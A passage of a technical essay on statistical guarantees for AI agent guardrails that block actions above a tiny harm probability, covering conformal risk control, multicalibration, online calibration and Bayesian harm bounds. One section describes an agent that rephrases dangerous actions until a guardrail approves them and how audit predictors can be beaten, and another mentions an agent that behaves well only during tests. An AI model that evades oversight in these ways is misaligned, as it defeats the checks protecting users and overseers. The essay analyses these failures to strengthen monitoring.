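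Even if the calibration data contain no harm, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 10^-6, that is 999,999 cases, and with fewer the guardrail blocks everything. With ten million cases, the developer can choose a setting that would have allowed up to nine harms among them.

The theorem requires about a million cases, a third of what a 95% confidence limit needs when there are no failures, because it limits the average risk over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Suppose three actions in a million would cause harm if nothing were blocked. About 5% of calibration sets with 999,999 cases would contain no harm, and a developer with one of those sets would let every action through, at three times the target risk. The theorem still holds because the other 95% of sets lead to stricter settings that bring the average down. But the developer has only one set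 and cannot tell which kind it is.

Blocking can also cause harm, for example if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving a database. A stricter setting may then increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of them if the choice of setting is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one case barely changes it.

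Researchers have started to apply the method to AI agents. *CORA* (2026) uses it for an agent that operates a phone, and limits how often the actions the agent carries out are harmful, with the limit set by the user. A limit of 10^-6 would require about a million phone actions with known outcomes.

### Recalibration with bins

Conformal risk control sets a threshold, but leaves the estimates as they were. To correct the estimates themselves, a developer can sort actions into bins by their original estimate and replace each estimate with the harm rate in its bin. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove how accurate this is when the cases are independent draws from one distribution, whatever that distribution is. With m bins, and with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

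√(2V ln(3m/α)/N) + 3 ln(3m/α)/N,

where N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their outcomes. If a bin contains no harm, V is zero and only the second term remains. For ten bins and 95% confidence, this is about 19/N, so the developer needs about 19 million harm-free cases in a bin to show that its harm rate is at most 10^-6. Much of that comes from the convenience of the formula, and an exact calculation for harm-free bins gives about 5.3 million.

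The more popular recalibration methods have no such guarantee. Temperature scaling and the similar Platt scaling turn every distinct score into a distinct probability. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of this type can be calibrated for all distributions, even with unlimited data. At 95% confidence, the error that such a method can guarantee never falls below 0.225. If every action has its own estimate, there is only one outcome to check each estimate against, and one outcome cannot show whether the risk was really 50% or the outcome was certain and the model failed to recognise this.

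This result is about the worst case, and temperature scaling often works well in practice. A developer can get the guarantee by rounding the estimates to a short list of values, such as one for each factor of ten. The guarantee then covers only the average risk among cases rounded to the same value.

### Why no method can vouch for each action

An interval that contains the true risk q of the particular action would be better. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers intervals that contain q for a share 1 − α of cases, under any distribution. It shows that if no case ever occurs twice in exactly the same form, the average length of these intervals has a minimum that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

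Suppose every action has q = 10^-6. The data would look the same if one action in a million were certain to cause harm and the rest were perfectly safe. The intervals have to be valid in both worlds, so they can't be short. When every action has the same q, and α is less than a half and at least q, the minimum average length is

q/(2α).

With q = 10^-6 and α = 0.05, this is 10^-5, or ten times the risk. That might be tolerable, but 95% coverage allows the intervals to be wrong for 50,000 of the guardrail's million daily actions, which could include all the dangerous ones. If the intervals may be wrong for only one action in a million, their average length must be at least 0.5.

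Saying more about an individual action requires an assumption, such as that similar actions have similar risks. People often assume this, but they must also decide which actions count as similar.

### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. This is stronger than a guarantee about the overall average but weaker than a guarantee for each action. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect people from unfair predictions. For example, a lender's model might be accurate on average for a poor neighbourhood but give everybody there the same low chance of repaying a loan, including those who would certainly repay it.

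The definition requires that, among the members of each group S who receive an estimate v, the average true probability is within α of v, apart from a small allowance for rare estimates. The groups may overlap, and there can be a huge number of them, for example every group that a small decision tree can pick out, but each must make up at least a share γ of all cases.

Multicalibration could expose some of the errors that cancel in an overall average. For example, 10,000 actions with q = 10^-4 might share an estimate of 10^-6 with 990,000 safe ones. If the collection includes the risky 1% as a group, checking that group would show a gap of about 10^-4. But the tolerance α is an absolute difference, so the predictor would still pass with α = 0.01. A developer would have to set α near 10^-6 to catch the error.

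In their simplest analysis, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a number of cases proportional to log(number of groups)/(α^6 γ^6) is enough. For α = 10^-6 and γ = 0.01, 1/(α^6 γ^6) is 10^48. This bound is very loose, and they also prove a better one. But the counting argument still applies to each group separately, so showing with 95% confidence that one group's harm rate is at most 10^-6 takes about three million harm-free cases from that group. The guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous type of action that makes up less than γ of the total.

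### Calibration on any sequence

Forecasters can guarantee calibration even if nothing about the data stays the same. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. In each round the forecaster chooses a probability while the opponent chooses whether the event happens, and then both see the result. The opponent knows the forecaster's method and all earlier rounds, but the forecaster can still be calibrated in the long run by choosing partly at random between forecasts.

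The usual measure of error in this game adds up, over all forecast values, the gap between the number of events and the number that the forecasts imply. A classic method keeps this total to the order of T^(2/3) after T rounds. It allows only m different forecasts, so rounding adds an error of about T/m and chance variation adds about √(mT). These two errors are roughly equal when m is about T^(1/3).

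This rate stood for more than two decades until Dagan and colleagues improved it slightly in 2025, though they proved only that a better forecaster exists. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, although a million forecasts would take on the order of 10^22 steps. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) then proved the first explicit exponent below two-thirds, 0.66294. No forecaster can do better than T^0.54389 in the worst case.

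For a guardrail that judges a million actions a day, the improvement lowers the guaranteed limit on total error from 10,000 to about 9,500, ignoring constant factors. Even the best possible method would have an error of about 1,800 in the worst case. These errors are measured in harms, so on a day with 100 harms, a forecaster that gave every action a zero probability of harm would have an error of only 100, well within the guarantee. At the T^(2/3) rate, the average error per forecast falls to 10^-6 after 10^18 forecasts, which would take the guardrail 2.7 billion years.

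Stronger guarantees are possible if the true probability changes only a few times. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives an algorithm whose total error in that case grows roughly as √T. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. At that rate, the average error reaches 10^-6 after about 10^12 forecasts, which would take 2,700 years at a million a day. A company with a billion actions a day would need under three years.

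The game also assumes that the opponent cannot see the current forecast before acting. This is doubtful for a guardrail, since a fraudster may learn that an email has passed the check before deciding how to use it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) shows that an opponent who sees the forecast can always defeat ordinary calibration by making the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

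A forecaster can still guarantee smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts such as 29.99% and 30.01%. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that its worst-case error is of order √T. But smooth calibration pools forecasts by their difference, so it treats 10^-6 and 10^-4 as almost the same forecast.

A method that only adjusts the threshold can do much better on an arbitrary sequence. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) analyses a simple rule in which the strictness changes after every action by

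γ × (loss − target),

where γ is now a step size. With a target of 10^-6, one harm makes the guardrail stricter by about γ, and it takes a million harmless actions to undo this. After T actions, the average loss is within C/T of the target, where C is at least four times the largest possible loss. Over a million actions, the guarantee therefore allows at least four harms more than the target of one. A small step makes C much larger. The rule doesn't need to know what blocked actions would have done, because they count as zero loss. But it reacts only after harm has occurred, which is acceptable for spam and useless for a disaster that must not happen even once.

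The guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Assumption | Promise | At 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases | The set misses the true outcome with probability at most α | 999,999 cases, or the set includes everything |
| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable cases; a stricter setting never adds harm | Expected loss on the next action is at most α | 999,999 cases, or the guardrail blocks everything |
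| Binning | Independent cases from one distribution | Each bin's harm rate is within a known margin | About 19 million harm-free cases per bin, by the general formula |
| Interval for each action | Independent cases from one distribution | The interval contains q for a share 1 − α of actions | Average length of at least 0.5 if it may miss only one in a million |
| Multicalibration | Independent cases; no very small groups | Error of at most α in every group | About three million harm-free cases per group |
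| Calibration on any sequence | The opponent cannot see the current forecast | Average error shrinks towards zero | About 10^18 forecasts at the classic rate |
| Threshold adjustment | Harm from allowed actions is visible | Average loss is within C/T of the target | At least four extra harms in a million actions |

### An agent that looks for approval

The first five guarantees in the table require future actions to resemble the calibration data. An agent working on a task may violate this requirement without any bad intentions, because when one plan is blocked, it tries others until one passes the guardrail.

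Suppose an agent considers 1,000 candidate actions that all have q = 10^-4, a hundred times the threshold. The predictor's estimates are centred on the truth on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About 2.3% of the estimates are then too low by a factor of 100 or more, so about 23 candidates are approved. The lowest estimate is typically around 10^-7.2, about 1,700 times too low. An agent that tries candidates one at a time needs 44 attempts on average to get one approved. This happens even though the predictor isn't biased towards approval: its average estimate is about 14 times the true risk, because the large overestimates outweigh the underestimates.

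Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, because choosing this way favors overestimated options. *Optimizer's curse*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate still averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their figures, confirmed that the effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, since the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one.

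Search can break a guarantee that was valid when the developer computed it. Suppose 5% of the million daily actions in the calibration data have q = 10^-4, with the same errors in the estimates, and the rest are practically harmless. The guardrail lets through 2.3% of the dangerous actions, which cause about 0.11 harms a day. If the agent then learns to rephrase or rearrange each dangerous action until it passes, all 50,000 get through and cause five harms a day, even though the predictor and the risk of each action are unchanged.

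One remedy is to collect calibration data only from the actions that the agent submits after its search. These resemble the actions it will submit next, as long as the agent stays the same. But if the developer tightens the threshold in response, the agent will search harder, and the data will be out of date again.

A second predictor, which the agent cannot consult, could audit the chosen action. If its errors are independent of the first predictor's and have the same spread, an action with q = 10^-4 has a 2.3% chance of passing the audit. However, two models with similar training data tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the candidate with the lowest of the 1,000 estimates has about an 84% chance of passing both. The audit also has to remain secret, because an agent with access to both predictors and 1,000 candidates has a 40% chance of finding one that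 passes, even when the errors are independent.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected for such options in general. If the true risks in the example varied around 10^-4 as widely as the errors do, an estimate of 10^-7.2 would give a posterior centred on 10^-5.6, and the guardrail would block the action. With the right prior, the number of candidates the agent searched makes no difference. But requiring a prior gives up the main attraction of the guarantees above.

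### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a system blocks an action, no one learns whether it would have caused harm. Lenders likewise learn whether an applicant will repay only if they grant the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a decision-maker learns only from accepted cases, a single round of retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

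Suppose the guardrail blocks 10,000 of the million actions proposed each day, and the rest cause one harm. The harm rate among all proposed actions could be anywhere from one in a million, if every blocked action was safe, to just over 1%, if every one would have caused harm. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate the range of extreme losses consistent with such partial data, and which hidden outcomes to uncover to narrow that range most for a given cost.

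A developer who uses conformal risk control can only make the threshold stricter, because of the missing outcomes. The method requires data on what each action would have done at every threshold under consideration. The guardrail's record contains this for thresholds at least as strict as the current one, but any looser threshold would have let through actions whose outcomes are unknown.

A randomised check fills the gap by letting a small random share of blocked actions through. If the share is 1%, each of these actions stands for 100 blocked ones. With 10,000 blocked actions a day, the developer would see 100 outcomes a day and need 82 years to collect three million. Much larger risks would show up sooner, but only by causing real harm. If the blocked actions had an average q of 10^-3, the check itself would cause one harm every ten days on average.

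For severe harms, the developer can run the sampled actions in a sandbox or ask experts what would have happened. This is much safer, but it gives the harm rate in the sandbox or according to the experts, which may differ from the real rate.

### When conditions change

New versions of the agent, new users and new kinds of attack all make old calibration data less relevant. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) finds that a threshold calibrated for one version of an automatic controller is not directly valid for the next. The paper adds a margin based on how much the update can change the system's behaviour. This is reasonable for a machine with known physics, but nobody knows how to calculate such a margin for an AI agent on the open internet.

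Reweighting the calibration data can help when only the mix of actions has changed. If the agent now deletes files three times as often as before, each deletion in the data counts three times. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning remains valid with such weights if the developer knows the weights exactly, the weights stay within fixed limits, and each particular action is as dangerous as before. The error bound grows with the square of the ratio of the largest possible weight to the smallest.

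In the weighted version of conformal risk control, the new action's share of the total weight replaces 1/(n + 1). If the average weight is 1, an action with a weight of 100 therefore needs about 100 million calibration cases. No reweighting is enough for a kind of action that never appeared in the old data.

Unlike most people who face changing data, an agent's developer can often compute how likely the old and new versions of the agent are to produce a given text. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights calibration data to allow for shifts that the agent's own decisions cause. It reports that earlier methods struggled to estimate the weights when an action combines many parts, such as a long text or a computer program. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average, but it also requires somebody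 to quantify the shift. The agent's own probabilities don't measure shifts that start outside the agent, such as a new type of fraud or a change in how a website works.

Online methods avoid the weights by learning as they go. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object that such methods usually limit only the long-run average error rate, which is of little use to an organisation that needs assurance today. They consider a language model that keeps learning inside a single organisation, and want a limit that holds at every moment on the error rate among the outputs it acts on. For each possible threshold, their method keeps a running bet against the claim that the risk at that threshold is above the target. If the claim is true, the bet has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so if it does grow that much, at any time, the result supports the threshold with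 95% confidence.

This removes the need for exchangeability but does not reduce the amount of data needed. With a target of 10^-6, each harmless action can multiply the stake by at most about 1.000001, so it takes about three million harmless actions to grow the stake twentyfold. The simplest test with no failures needs the same number. Other bounds for changing data do not require so many similar cases, but they assume a set of theories that includes the true one.

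## The case for a Bayesian estimate

Without a theory of the world, it takes about a million similar cases or more to support a threshold of 10^-6, and for the worst harms nobody will ever have them. Advocates of Bayesian methods hope to replace most of those cases with other knowledge. Their argument has four premises:

1. Serious harms are too rare or too new for anyone to count.
2. Their probability therefore has to come from theories that other evidence supports.
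3. Several theories fit that evidence and disagree about harm.
4. A good estimate reflects this disagreement, which the Bayesian posterior does and a single best-fitting model does not.

### Harms that nobody can count

One objection is that operators can estimate the chance of large harms by counting smaller ones, such as deleted files, misdirected payments and near misses. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends a check of this kind. If an argument about catastrophes also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, people can compare those predictions with the record. But to get from a thousand deleted files to the chance of losing a hospital's records, the operator needs a theory of how small failures grow into large ones. The objection does hold for common harms such as spam, where counting works well.

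Theories make it possible to predict harm using evidence from other cases. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs both slow breathing can predict that the combination is dangerous before anyone has taken it. Similarly, a predictor with information about how a backup system works may be able to predict that a command will erase the backups, even if no one has ever run it.

Critics may object that the resulting probabilities are not objective. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds with the case of Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to people who want to wait for objective numbers. But a guardrail has to distinguish a probability of 10^-6 from one of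 10^-4, and the engineers could give a useful warning without that precision.

### When theories disagree

Suppose an agent has passed thousands of safety tests. It may be safe, or it may recognise tests and behave well only during them. The test results are equally probable under both theories, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the theories' relative weights. Even a large amount of data can only separate theories that predict different data, and theories about severe harm often differ only about situations that have not yet occurred.

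In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training rewards a good fit, so a model can do just as well by assigning all its probability to either one. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to average over both. The same applies to ambiguous instructions, where an action may be safe under one reading and dangerous under another.

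For an action a and data D, this average is the posterior predictive probability:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, τ) × P(τ | D),

where the sum runs over all theories τ. If a theory with a weight of 51% gives the action a harm probability of 10^-9, and one with a weight of 49% gives it 10^-3, the average is about 4.9 × 10^-4. The guardrail blocks the action. A predictor that used only the better-supported theory would return 10^-9 and let it through.

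The formula also shows that p can be at most 10^-6 only if the theories under which harm is certain have a combined weight of no more than one in a million. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes 20 more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a millionth of the other's weight. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer text, so the choice of language for writing down theories can determine whether an action passes.

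Averaging by the posterior is one of several ways to take disagreement between theories into account. A developer could also train ten models and give them equal weight, or use the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The classic defence of the Bayesian average is coherence. If someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. This is a reason to update by Bayes' rule, but it puts hardly any limits on the prior. A practical objection is that nobody knows how to do the calculation for a rich set of theories. One of Bengio's co-authors, introducing their 2024 paper online, agreed that obtaining such a "Bayesian oracle" is the hard part.

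### What a prior saves

Suppose a developer somehow knows that an action's true harm probability q is either 10^-6 or 10^-4, and considers the two equally likely. Each harm-free trial multiplies the odds in favour of 10^-6 by

(1 − 10^-6) / (1 − 10^-4) ≈ 1.000099.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the developer needs ln(100)/0.000099, or about 46,500, harm-free trials. Without the assumption, the developer needs three million harm-free trials to show with 95% confidence that q is at most 10^-6. A single harm would then divide the odds by 100, returning them to their starting value.

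Even at 100 to 1, the guardrail would block the action. The posterior predictive probability is about 2 × 10^-6, because the unlikely theory contributes as much to the average as the likely one. If the lower value were 10^-7, the estimate would fall to the threshold after about 47,000 trials.

The reduction in trials is justified only if q must be one of the two values. If q is really 10^-5, there is a 63% chance that 46,500 trials will pass without harm, and the developer will then be confident in a value ten times too low. Including 10^-5 as a third possibility prevents this, but it takes about 512,000 harm-free trials to favour 10^-6 over 10^-5 by 100 to 1. Favouring 10^-6 over 2 × 10^-6 by the same ratio takes 4.6 million, more than the test without any prior requires.

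So the developer has to justify the gap between the two values, which is sometimes possible. For example, a safety valve may be either intact or stuck, with known failure rates for both, and then a few tests can replace millions. It is much harder to justify assuming that the risk of an AI agent's action is either 10^-6 or 10^-4 and nothing in between. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid calls the Bayesian machinery "just handle turning" and says the difficulty lies in knowing what to feed into it.

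### Does a Bayesian expect to be calibrated?

Discussions with doctors about probabilistic predictions led Dawid to ask when such predictions have anything to do with what happens. In 1982, Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated. The forecaster gives a probability for each event in an endless sequence and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A critic chooses which forecasts to test, using any rule that does not depend on the outcome of the event itself. The critic might pick every action with an estimate near 10^-6, or every action that comes right after a harm. If this test set never ends, the forecaster is certain that

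(number of events − sum of the forecasts) / (number of forecasts)

will shrink to zero.

This is because, by the forecaster's own probabilities, the error Y − p has an average of zero on each occasion, given everything known beforehand. Each forecast is therefore like a fair bet. The critic can choose when to bet but cannot see the result first, and so cannot make the errors accumulate in one direction.

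This certainty is awkward, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. A forecaster might name a temperature each day that they think the day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and find after many days that the maximum exceeded it 80% of the time. If they are coherent, they must still give tomorrow's forecast a 50% chance of being too low, because it should already reflect any lesson from past errors. Dawid found this hard to accept. Being certain of one's own calibration conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which says that nobody should give a probability of zero to something that might happen. He concluded that forecasters should be ready to correct or replace their own probabilities when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent.

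Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for any choice of prior, there is a possible world in which the resulting forecasts are miscalibrated. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. It is 70% whenever the forecaster says 20%, and 20% whenever the forecaster says 80%. The chance differs from the forecast at every value, so the forecaster is never calibrated. Foster and Vohra later proved that forecasters can avoid this failure in some versions of the example by choosing at random between nearby forecasts.

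Dawid replied that such sequences are extremely special. According to Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Dawid argued that every Bayesian forecaster whose method a computer could run gives a total probability of zero to the sequences that defeat all such forecasters. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, also proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass all his calibration tests must agree in the long run, so forecasters who keep disagreeing cannot all pass them on the same data.

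Belot objects that the reply relies on the forecasters' own opinion of their chances. He proves that each forecasting method fails on typical sequences, in a standard topological sense of "typical". But this sense has little to do with how often something happens. By the same standard, the share of heads in a typical endless series of coin tosses never settles down, although with real coins it does. Neither side's mathematics can establish how likely the actual world is to resemble Oakes's example. For a guardrail, that likelihood depends mostly on whether an agent or attacker can see the estimates and react to them.

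Expecting to be calibrated is also a very weak achievement. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but will be wrong within days. Dawid's theorem guarantees calibration in the real world only if the forecaster's theories include the true one and the data can identify it. A forecaster whose theories are all wrong will be just as certain of being calibrated.

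The theorem also requires the forecaster to see the outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster who doesn't see them, and who regards a set of events as exchangeable, expects to be calibrated on those events only if they also seem independent. If a million actions are all harmful when one unlikely theory is true and all safe otherwise, the forecaster expects a harm rate of either 100% or zero. An estimate of 10^-6 for each action can then be reasonable even though the forecaster is certain that it won't match the frequency.

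Dawid himself thought the dilemma harmless for a system that people build, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its builders never regarded it as infallible, so they can modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. The same applies to a guardrail if its developers discover that its predictions are wrong. With errors near 10^-6, they may not discover this for years, or may discover it only when a disaster happens.

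### When the calculation itself is wrong

A probability calculation can be flawed, and a flaw can matter far more than the number it produces. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10^-9. This is really the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a 10^-3 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-3 if the argument is flawed. The second part is then 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, and the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

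There are at least some data for estimating the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These figures are only a rough guide, because few rounding errors could make a deadly experiment look safe, and a serious flaw may never lead to a retraction.

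The chance that a safety argument contains an error can also be estimated by counting its steps. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step has a 10^-4 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Nobody pointed this out until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected analysis gave a risk below 10^-12, so in this case the flaw had not concealed any danger.

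The probability of harm if the argument is flawed is much harder to set, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of it. A reasonable starting point is the estimate people would have made without the argument. Backup arguments can then lower that estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. If that was wrong, known physics still implied that the black holes could not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If that was wrong too, the long survival of dense stars ruled out the kind of black hole that could consume the Earth quickly. All three arguments would have to fail for a black hole to do so, although a mistake in the underlying physics might affect more than one.

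Extremely small probabilities are therefore hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the collider. Even if a flaw in the argument left only a 10^-12 chance of disaster, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 10^-28 to justify that figure. Some small probabilities are still credible. People trust lottery odds because an ordinary ticket would be very unlikely to win even if the draw were rigged.

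A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of 10^-9 can fall by at most 10^-9, while it could rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the report's 10^-9 should stand, the combined estimate is about 10^-7.

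### Correcting a guardrail's estimate

A learned predictor's output can also be wrong in ways that the output does not include. The posterior predictive formula averages over theories of the world, but a bug or a badly trained network can spoil the average itself. Let f be the chance that an estimate is worthless, and h the probability of harm when it is. The corrected estimate is

(1 − f)p + fh.

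The guardrail with c = 10^-6 blocks any action for which the product fh is 10^-6 or more, however small p is. If f and h are the same for every action, the correction either makes the threshold slightly stricter or blocks everything. It becomes useful when they differ between kinds of action. Suppose two actions both have p = 10^-9 and f = 1%. For reading a file, h might be 10^-7, because such actions rarely do damage whatever the predictor's output, and the corrected estimate is only 2 × 10^-9. For an unfamiliar command to a power station, h might be 10^-3, which raises the corrected estimate to 10^-5, so the guardrail should block the command.

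Developers can measure f to some extent by testing the predictor on cases with known risks. If the tests show that f is at most 0.1%, the guardrail can safely approve actions with h below about 10^-3. To approve an action that would otherwise be very likely to cause harm, f would have to be around 10^-6, which is as hard to show as a harm rate of 10^-6. An agent that searches for actions that pass will also make f higher in use than in the tests.

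## A Bayesian upper bound on the probability of harm

The posterior average can be far below q, the true probability of harm. Suppose a theory with a weight of 1% predicts that an action will certainly cause harm, and all the other theories give it no chance of harm. The average is 0.01, but if the 1% theory is true, q is 1, a hundred times the estimate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Bengio and colleagues look for a number that q is unlikely to exceed, whichever theory is true.

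They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority, but the highest harm probability given by any member is always at least as high as the right member's. A guardrail that used the highest figure would be safe, but with a large committee it would also be useless, because somebody would always predict disaster. The guardrail therefore has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

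### Three theories and one action

Suppose three theories remain after the data are in, and the guardrail has to judge one action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10^-6 | 9 × 10^-7 |
| B | 0.09 | 10^-4 | 9 × 10^-6 |
| C | 0.01 | 10^-1 | 10^-3 |

The posterior average is the sum of the last column, about 10^-3, and nearly all of it comes from C.

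Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules. In one, the bound is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Here that theory is C, so the bound is 0.1.

The other rule ranks the theories by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest harm probability among the shortlisted theories. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps B because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and drops C because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1, so the bound is 10^-4. With α = 0.005, the rule also keeps C, and the bound is 0.1.

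A guardrail with c = 10^-6 would block the action in all these cases. But the shortlist rule's safety depends on α, and the rule isn't always more cautious than the average. With α = 0.05, its bound is a tenth of the average. With α = 0.1, B also drops off the shortlist, the bound falls to 10^-6, and the guardrail allows an action whose average harm probability is a thousand times the threshold.

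### When the observations are independent

The largest-product rule is meant for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, the list is finite or countable, and no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. Then, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as the data grow. This is the paper's Proposition 3.1, which follows from a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949.

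The harm bound, Proposition 3.3, needs one more step. Once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, let w be that weight and q the theory's harm probability. Let w' and h be the weight and harm probability of the theory the rule picks. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, so w'h ≥ wq. Since w ≥ w', we also have wh ≥ w'h ≥ wq, and dividing by w gives h ≥ q.

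The proposition guarantees that the bound will hold from some number of observations onward, but it doesn't give that number, and nobody can tell from the data whether it has been reached. Before then, the bound can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.5, while a rival has a weight of 0.999 and a harm probability of 10^-3. The rival has the larger product of weight and harm probability, so the rule uses the rival's harm probability as the bound, which is 500 times too low.

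The wait may also be long. On average, each observation raises the log of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by a fixed amount, which measures how differently the two predict the data. If the two theories disagree only about whether one kind of action causes harm with probability 10^-6 or 10^-4, telling them apart takes tens of thousands of such actions, as in the earlier example. If they disagree only about situations that have not yet occurred, the ratio does not change. The requirement that theories make different predictions excludes this last case, which matters most for severe harms.

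### When the agent affects its own data

Independence is unrealistic for an agent because what it does today affects what it sees tomorrow. Without independence, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues rely on the weaker fact that the true theory's weight rarely falls very far. For this part, they also drop the requirement that theories make different predictions.

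The argument is based on the inverse of the true theory's weight, which rises when the true theory looks less plausible. Suppose two theories have equal weights, so the inverse is 2. The true theory gives an alert tomorrow a probability of 20%, and its rival gives it 60%. If there is an alert, the true theory's weight falls to 0.25 and the inverse rises to 4. If there is none, the weight rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. The actual probability of an alert is 20%, so the average inverse tomorrow is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as today.

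This is no coincidence. Let i* be the true theory, W the inverse of its current weight, P*(z) the probability it gives to a new observation z, and M(z) the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the new inverse after seeing z is

W × M(z) / P*(z).

To find its average, we weight each z by how often it really occurs, which is P*(z):

Σ P*(z) × W × M(z) / P*(z) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W.

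P*(z) cancels, and the probabilities M(z) add up to at most 1. They add up to less than 1 if some rival theories give positive probability to observations that the true theory rules out. A quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far, is called a supermartingale.

A supermartingale that is never negative is unlikely ever to become much larger than it was at the start. Ville's inequality states that the chance of it ever rising by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. Suppose a share never gains value on average but has more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold at some point. Somebody could buy it, sell if it ever reached twenty times the purchase price, and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption. The running bets of Khosravi and Huo also depend on this inequality.

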